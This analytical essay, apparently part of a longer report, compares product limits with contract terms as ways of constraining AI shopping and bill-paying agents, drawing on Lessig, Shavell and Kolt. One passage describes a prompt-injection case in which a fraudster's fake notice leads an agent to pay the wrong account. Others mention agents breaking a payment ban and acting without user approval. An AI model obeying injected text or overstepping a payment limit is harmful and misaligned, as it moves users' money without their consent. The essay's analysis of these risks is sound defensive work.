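In a comment below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees problems whichever way the law goes. If websites add more contractual barriers, people may take on serious legal risks without knowing it, because hardly anyone checks whether they have permission to visit a site in a particular way. But Amazon had made it very clear that it didn't want these agents in its store, and there is a case for the law respecting that. In practice, Amazon is much more likely to block an agent or close an account than to sue someone for letting software shop for them.

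### Sites that turned agents away

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a popup stating that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

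The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if it changes the account of how the Assistant works, because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

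Other companies restricted agents over the following weeks. The table combines two summaries of press reports, one by InternetUA and one by Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*.

| Company | Position in October and November 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents from customer accounts, citing security |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents from customer accounts, citing security |
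| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
| eBay | Bans unauthorised agents that buy for users |
| Delta | Has no system for outside agents to book tickets |
| Walmart | Its security checks have interrupted Muse, but it says it didn't design them to do so |

Neely lists Delta among the companies stopping agents, but InternetUA says the airline hasn't confirmed that it deliberately blocks any. Users have also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, though they can't easily tell a deliberate ban from an overly strict fraud filter.

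Retailers also have commercial reasons for keeping agents out. When customers send agents to shop for them, a retailer loses the chance to show those customers advertisements and recommendations, and Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites.

Meta responds that a site that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer who sent it. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works better for a service that Meta advertises as able to shop at Amazon than for a browser agent that ends up there while looking for a phone charger for its user.

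## Which constrains an agent better, a product limit or a contract term?

A product limit usually constrains the agent itself better than a contract term does, because it can stop an action before it happens, such as a payment to the wrong account. A contract term can only help settle who loses the money and whether anyone loses access to the service. But terms cover many situations that nobody can write into software, and a provider can remove its own product limit at any time.

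### Paying an electricity bill

Suppose a user types "pay my electricity bill from my bank account". The agent has to find the amount due, open the bank's website, get into the account, fill in the supplier's details and send the payment. The table shows what restricts the agent at each step, as of late November 2026 for OpenAI and August 2026 for Anthropic and Google. A "trained habit" includes anything that depends on the model following its training or instructions.

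| Step | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Claude in Chrome, Auto mode | Gemini's auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task | Nothing | Nothing | User's approval of a plan |
| Open the bank's site | User's approval | User's approval | User's approval, which code triggers |
| Log in | User types the password, and code hides it from the model | Nothing if the user is already signed in | Nothing if the user is already signed in |
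| Fill in the payee and amount | Trained habit | Trained habit and the automatic check | Trained habit and the User Alignment Critic |
| Send the payment | Trained habit of asking, then the user's approval | A ban, probably a trained habit | Trained habit of handing over, then the user pays |
| Send it anyway, if the habit fails | Contract only, as far as OpenAI describes | Contract, and perhaps the automatic check | Contract, and perhaps the Critic |

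The checking models may not help much in the last row, because the user asked for a payment. They might catch a transfer to a stranger, but a payment to the right supplier for the wrong amount looks like the payment the user requested.

Some of these protections also lapse with repeated use. OpenAI lists signing in to a utility account to compare plans as one use of the cloud browser, so finding the bill should be routine. By the second month, ChatGPT no longer needs permission to open the bank's site, because the user has already given it. The bank will probably require another login, since banks end sessions quickly. If the user gives the same job to a dot, they have to take over to transfer the money.

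Anthropic's ban has a different gap. Claude could copy the supplier's account number incorrectly and leave the user to click "Pay". If the user clicks without checking, they have made the payment themselves, as the rule requires, but the money goes to the wrong account.

For many Americans, the bank would block an agent from paying the bill anyway. In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The banks still let authorised connectors read balances. Schwab's connector can look up a balance but can't transfer funds, according to IT之家.

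Banks have also begun rewriting their terms of service to ban agents, according to Barmann (2026) in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*. A bank can block only the agents it recognises, and an extension working in the customer's own browser may look much like the customer. The new terms cover those agents too, but the bank can enforce the terms only if it finds out about the agent.

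### How much autonomy does each leave?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The right-hand column applies the scale to the electricity bill.

| Level | User's role | How the bill gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user pays it, and the agent helps when asked, for example by finding the account number |
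| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the steps, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for preferences, such as which account to use |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a login or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the user can only read the log or switch the agent off |

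The cloud browser is at level 4 at payment because it does the work and asks the user to approve it. Claude in Chrome is closer to level 2 because the user has to complete the payment, and the same is true of Gemini when it hands over the browser. Claude's Skip mode is near level 5 for most other actions, although the user can still step in, unlike the observer in Feng and colleagues' level 5.

A single rating for a whole product hides these differences. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2. The AI Agent Index gave its successor a range from 2 to 4, because users could take control or give feedback, but the agent sometimes went ahead if they didn't reply. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (July 2026) uses the same scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A company would have to apply that advice separately to each action of an agent like a dot, since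 the user makes bank transfers personally but only approves card purchases.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which is how far an agent operates without user involvement, from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. A calculator running unsupervised has high autonomy but little agency. Disabling an action reduces agency, and a confirmation prompt reduces autonomy. A contract term does neither directly. OpenAI's rule against automating high-stakes financial transactions without human review requires the user to act as an approver, but it doesn't move the agent from level 5 to level 4 on their autonomy scale.

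The paper also proposes a way to measure the level. A tester first runs the agent on a task with nobody available to help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. On the electricity bill task, the cloud browser should fail the first round, because it waits for a confirmation that never comes, and pass once somebody can approve the payment. Claude in Chrome would need a person to make the payment. If either agent paid during the first round, its limit would have failed, and it would score a higher level than its maker intended.

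### Whom can a contract bind?

The idea that software can regulate people as law does is older than these agents. In his 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig argued that code is the regulator of the online world because it sets the terms on which people use that world. For example, a website's code can determine whether visitors can stay anonymous, regardless of privacy law.

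The comparison with law has limits, and so does Lessig's comparison of code with architecture. *Regulation by Software* argues that programs are far more intricate and fragile than buildings, since someone can hack a program into destroying itself but can't do that to a highway. Prompt injection exploits this kind of fragility, because a sentence on a page can defeat a limit that depends on a model reading the page correctly.

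Even so, a fragile limit can obstruct an attacker whom a contract can't stop. A fraudster might email the user a fake notice saying that the electricity supplier has changed its bank details. The agent could read it while looking for the bill and fill in the fraudster's account number. The fraudster never agreed to OpenAI's usage policies and wouldn't be deterred by losing a ChatGPT account. A prompt that shows the payee's name at least gives the user a chance to notice.

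Contracts don't bind the model either. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines the usual ways of controlling human agents such as employees and brokers, which include bonuses, supervision, dismissal and lawsuits. An AI agent doesn't by default value money or freedom, so a fine gives it no reason to follow the rules. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They target motivation, which a dishonest broker lacks, but an AI agent that pays the wrong supplier more often lacks competence.

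Supervision transfers better because software can record every click, but Kolt points out that monitoring only identifies a problem. Somebody still has to prevent or punish it. If an agent pays a bill in a few seconds, the record may be useful only in a dispute over a refund.

A contract term can still influence the model if the provider builds it into the product. Google says auto browse has safeguards to help it recognise tasks that may violate Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and avoid acting on them. Users also agree to follow the policy, so they are still in breach if the safeguards miss a violation.

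### What does enforcement cost?

Steven Shavell studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which applies after one. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012), he gives the example of a restaurant deciding whether to install sprinklers. The sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. This reduces the expected loss by $3,000, so they are worth installing.

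Suppose it costs $500 to find out whether a restaurant has sprinklers. Under a safety rule that inspectors always enforce, the state spends $500 on every restaurant. Under liability, a court investigates only after a fire. The threat of paying $100,000 is enough to persuade the owner to install the sprinklers, so the chance of a fire is 1% and the expected cost of checking is:

1% × $500 = $5

A confirmation prompt resembles the inspection, because the user spends time on it whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose checking a payment takes 20 seconds, the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and sorting out a mistake takes two hours. Skipping the prompt saves 20 seconds but adds an average of 7.2 seconds spent on mistakes, for a net saving of 12.8 seconds per payment. If the bill is $120 and the user never gets the money back after a mistake, the average loss is 12 cents per payment. Skipping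 the prompt would then be worthwhile for anyone who values their time at more than about $34 an hour. For a rent payment of $1,200, the threshold is about $340 an hour, so checking is worthwhile for most people.

These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the user would catch every mistake. Still, they suggest why a provider might reasonably ask the user about large payments and let small ones through.

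Shavell's argument matters much less when software does the checking. Once a programmer has written a rule that blocks payments above $200, applying it to another million payments costs almost nothing. Waiting until after the harm to act therefore saves very little, and the rule also prevents the harm. Using a model to check costs more than a simple rule, but far less than paying a person to do it.

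Contracts keep one of the advantages Shavell identified. A court examines only the few cases that go wrong, so it has time to look at each closely and can consider far more than a fire code covers. Contract terms can therefore be vague and depend on context. A programmer can enforce "never pay more than $200" but not "pay only bills that are really due", because whether a bill is due can depend on facts such as whether the user moved out in June or what the supplier agreed on the phone.

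OpenAI's rule on high-stakes transactions is similarly vague, since it covers those that materially affect access to essential services. Paying an electricity bill probably isn't high-stakes ordinarily, but it may well be when the supplier is about to cut off the power. Both payments look the same on the bank's website.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a broader comparison, in which the better choice depends on administrative costs, who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, and whether anyone would sue them. Knowledge does not settle the choice here, because the user knows what the household owes and the provider knows how often its agent makes mistakes. Ability to pay and the likelihood of a lawsuit both favour product limits. Fraudsters are hard to find, and few people would go to court over $120.

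The analogy isn't exact. Shavell had in mind a public authority that wants to reduce harm overall, while OpenAI and Google also profit when people use their agents more. Liability works in his model because it falls on the person who could have taken the precaution, but the providers' terms don't always assign it to that person.

### Who pays, and who can object?

Google tells auto browse users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Anthropic also makes users responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf. If Gemini paid an electricity bill twice, the user would have to get the second payment back from the supplier.

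Kolt suggests instead basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A provider can test and redesign the agent, and can compensate many customers. The user can check the payee but can't retrain the model. On this basis, the provider should bear at least part of the loss when its agent skips a confirmation, and the user should bear a larger share of the loss after approving a prompt that plainly showed the wrong amount.

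Kolt cites the objection that, under the usual rules of agency (the law on acting for someone else), a person is less likely to be liable for an agent's wrongdoing the less they control it. A company could then reduce its liability by giving its agent more freedom. Kolt's framework comes from the common law, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this research, objects that such work leaves out civil law and other legal systems. Liability would need to be analyzed separately for a customer in Berlin or Tokyo.

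Banks don't yet have contracts with agent developers that settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Schwab blocks third-party agents because neither the bank nor the customer controls them and it is unclear who would be responsible if something went wrong, its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said, according to IT之家. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, PYMNTS reported. The lack of a contract led to a technical limit here, and that limit may loosen once a contract exists.

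Terms are easier to look up than product limits. Anyone can read OpenAI's dated usage policies, though few people do, whereas a user may learn about a product limit only when the agent stops. Lessig (1999) raised the same problem in *The Code Is the Law*. He asked whether regulation by code happens in the open, and wrote of companies that write closed code: "Let them publish their regulations, so the regulated can choose."

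Anthropic comes closest with its list of prohibited actions, although its guides contradict each other. A user who thinks a restriction is wrong can send feedback, but none of the three companies' guides to these agents describes a way to appeal. OpenAI does let people appeal account suspensions, so a customer can challenge the penalty for breaking a contract term but not a product limit that stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill.

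### Hard limits, informed users or both?

Hard limits make the most sense when a mistake is permanent and the rule is simple. If the model never receives the bank password, the user doesn't have to trust the model's judgment, read a prompt carefully or hope for a refund. The limit works as well for someone who has never heard of prompt injection. Hard limits also protect people who have no contract with the provider, such as a colleague whose files the agent might delete.

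The main weakness of a product limit is that it treats all users alike. A wealthy user who would happily risk $120 to avoid a chore gets the same ban as someone who couldn't make rent after losing that much.

People who would leave the decision to informed users can point out that we already allow adults to let other people handle their money. Someone who has an assistant pay the household bills accepts some risk of error. The user also knows which bills are genuine and how much a mistake would hurt. There is also demand for using AI this way, as PYMNTS reports that 37% of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking. Feng and colleagues write that a person who steps in can make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow.

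The argument assumes users are informed, but Anthropic hasn't published how often Claude breaks its ban on payments, so users can't weigh the risk. Most of the paid testers in its experiment also approved a plainly dangerous command. Kolt quotes legal scholars who find it somewhat circular to ask people to monitor a system built to improve on human performance. PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, which doesn't suggest that they want to take on the risk without safeguards. The argument is stronger for a bill, where the user bears most of the loss, than for emails to strangers.

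Combining product limits with contract terms does best on most of the criteria. Shavell reached a similar result for safety rules and liability in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Regulators don't know enough about each risk to set perfect rules, and liability is too weak when the people responsible can't pay or nobody sues, so using both is generally better than using either alone. Shavell later argued that satisfying a safety rule shouldn't excuse someone from liability, because regulators can't examine as much as courts do. By the same reasoning, a provider shouldn't escape responsibility for a badly designed payment page just because it showed a confirmation prompt.

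Some contract terms forbid people to remove a product limit. Google's 2025 documentation, for example, forbids developers to bypass a confirmation request. Such a term is much easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose like fraud, because an investigator can read the code or the log to find out whether a developer's program asked the user before paying, but has to work out what the user was thinking to establish an intent to commit fraud. The limit also makes honest mistakes rarer, so fewer disputes arise.

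Rules against removing limits have drawbacks, including the risk to independent researchers who test whether a limit works. They also apply only to users and developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its usage policies to keep a limit in place. A large business might be able to negotiate a contract that requires notice before the provider lifts a limit, but a monthly subscriber can't.

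### Do product limits last?

Sceptics can argue that a product limit lasts only as long as it suits the company that sells the agent. Lessig gave the general reason in 2000 when he wrote that code protects what its writers choose to protect, and that their choices depend on their incentives. If customers don't demand privacy and the law doesn't require it, he wrote, the code won't provide it.

OpenAI's record gives the argument some support. In July 2025 it trained its agent to refuse bank transfers. By late November 2026, its cloud browser could sign in to websites and make payments after a confirmation. Between those dates, OpenAI tried repeatedly to make shopping part of its business. Its first attempt, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale. Merchants found the fee too expensive, the checkout process was prone to errors, and OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026,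 according to *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026).

In June, Visa announced that it had built its payment network into ChatGPT, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, said that when people find something they want to buy, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint", according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a small share of their shopping would be worth a great deal, and a rule that stopped the agent at the checkout would have made it harder for OpenAI to win that business.

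The companies can reply that they relaxed their rules because they had built better protections. This is true in several cases, although each new protection still leaves some risk.

| Change | New protection | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud browser accepts logins | A form that hides the password, and a phishing check | The account stays open to later tasks |
| Dots can buy things with Wallet | A fingerprint or similar check before each purchase | Cards that shops have already stored |
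| Claude can open financial sites after asking | Stronger defences against prompt injection | The user may approve without reading |
| Auto mode becomes the default in Claude's Cowork side panel | A check on every action, which outside experts tried to defeat | Mistakes that a careful user would have caught |
| Watch mode disappears along with the products that had it | None that OpenAI has presented as a replacement | Nobody may be watching |

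Wallet is the best evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to let agents buy things, and it could have just trained them to ask first. Instead, it built a system in which the agent has no card number to use until the user approves. Lessig had described a similar design for proving identity, which would let people show they were adults without revealing their names. Banks and card networks had their own reasons to want such a system. Ortutay and Sweet report that banks feared disputes over purchases customers said they hadn't authorised.

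Watch mode is better evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI moved users to products that can keep working while the user is away, and did not explain why watch mode was no longer needed.

Other limits have become stricter even though that made the product less useful. Anthropic's pilot in August 2025 let Claude buy things after asking the user, and a year later its permissions guide prohibited purchases in every mode. Anthropic may have decided that the fraud, refunds and bad publicity would outweigh the feature's value, in which case the limit served its commercial interest.

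Banks have a commercial interest in strict limits too. Keeping other companies' agents from moving money protects customers, but it also reduces competition for the banks' own services. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan is building a cash-management feature called Smart Cash and Schwab is rolling out a product called Charley. The banks' limits may therefore last longer than OpenAI's, even if they are no better designed.

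The sceptics are therefore right that commercial interest determines much of what happens to a limit, but wrong to assume that it always favours removal. Providers are most likely to remove limits that block something many customers want and competitors offer. Whether this makes users less safe depends on what replaces the limits, and so far the replacements have ranged from very good to none at all.

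Contract terms are no more permanent than product limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their usage policies in November 2026, and the new OpenAI policy no longer mentions stock trading by name. But anyone can compare the dated versions of a policy. Customers have no such record when a provider changes a model's training, and the agent may start doing something it used to refuse.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would make such changes harder to miss. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent new tools or moved it to a new environment, with a faster procedure for minor updates. OpenAI added logins to the cloud browser within about two months of launching it. Under this scheme, an examiner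 would have had to treat that as a major change and finish the review in a few weeks, or OpenAI would have had to wait.
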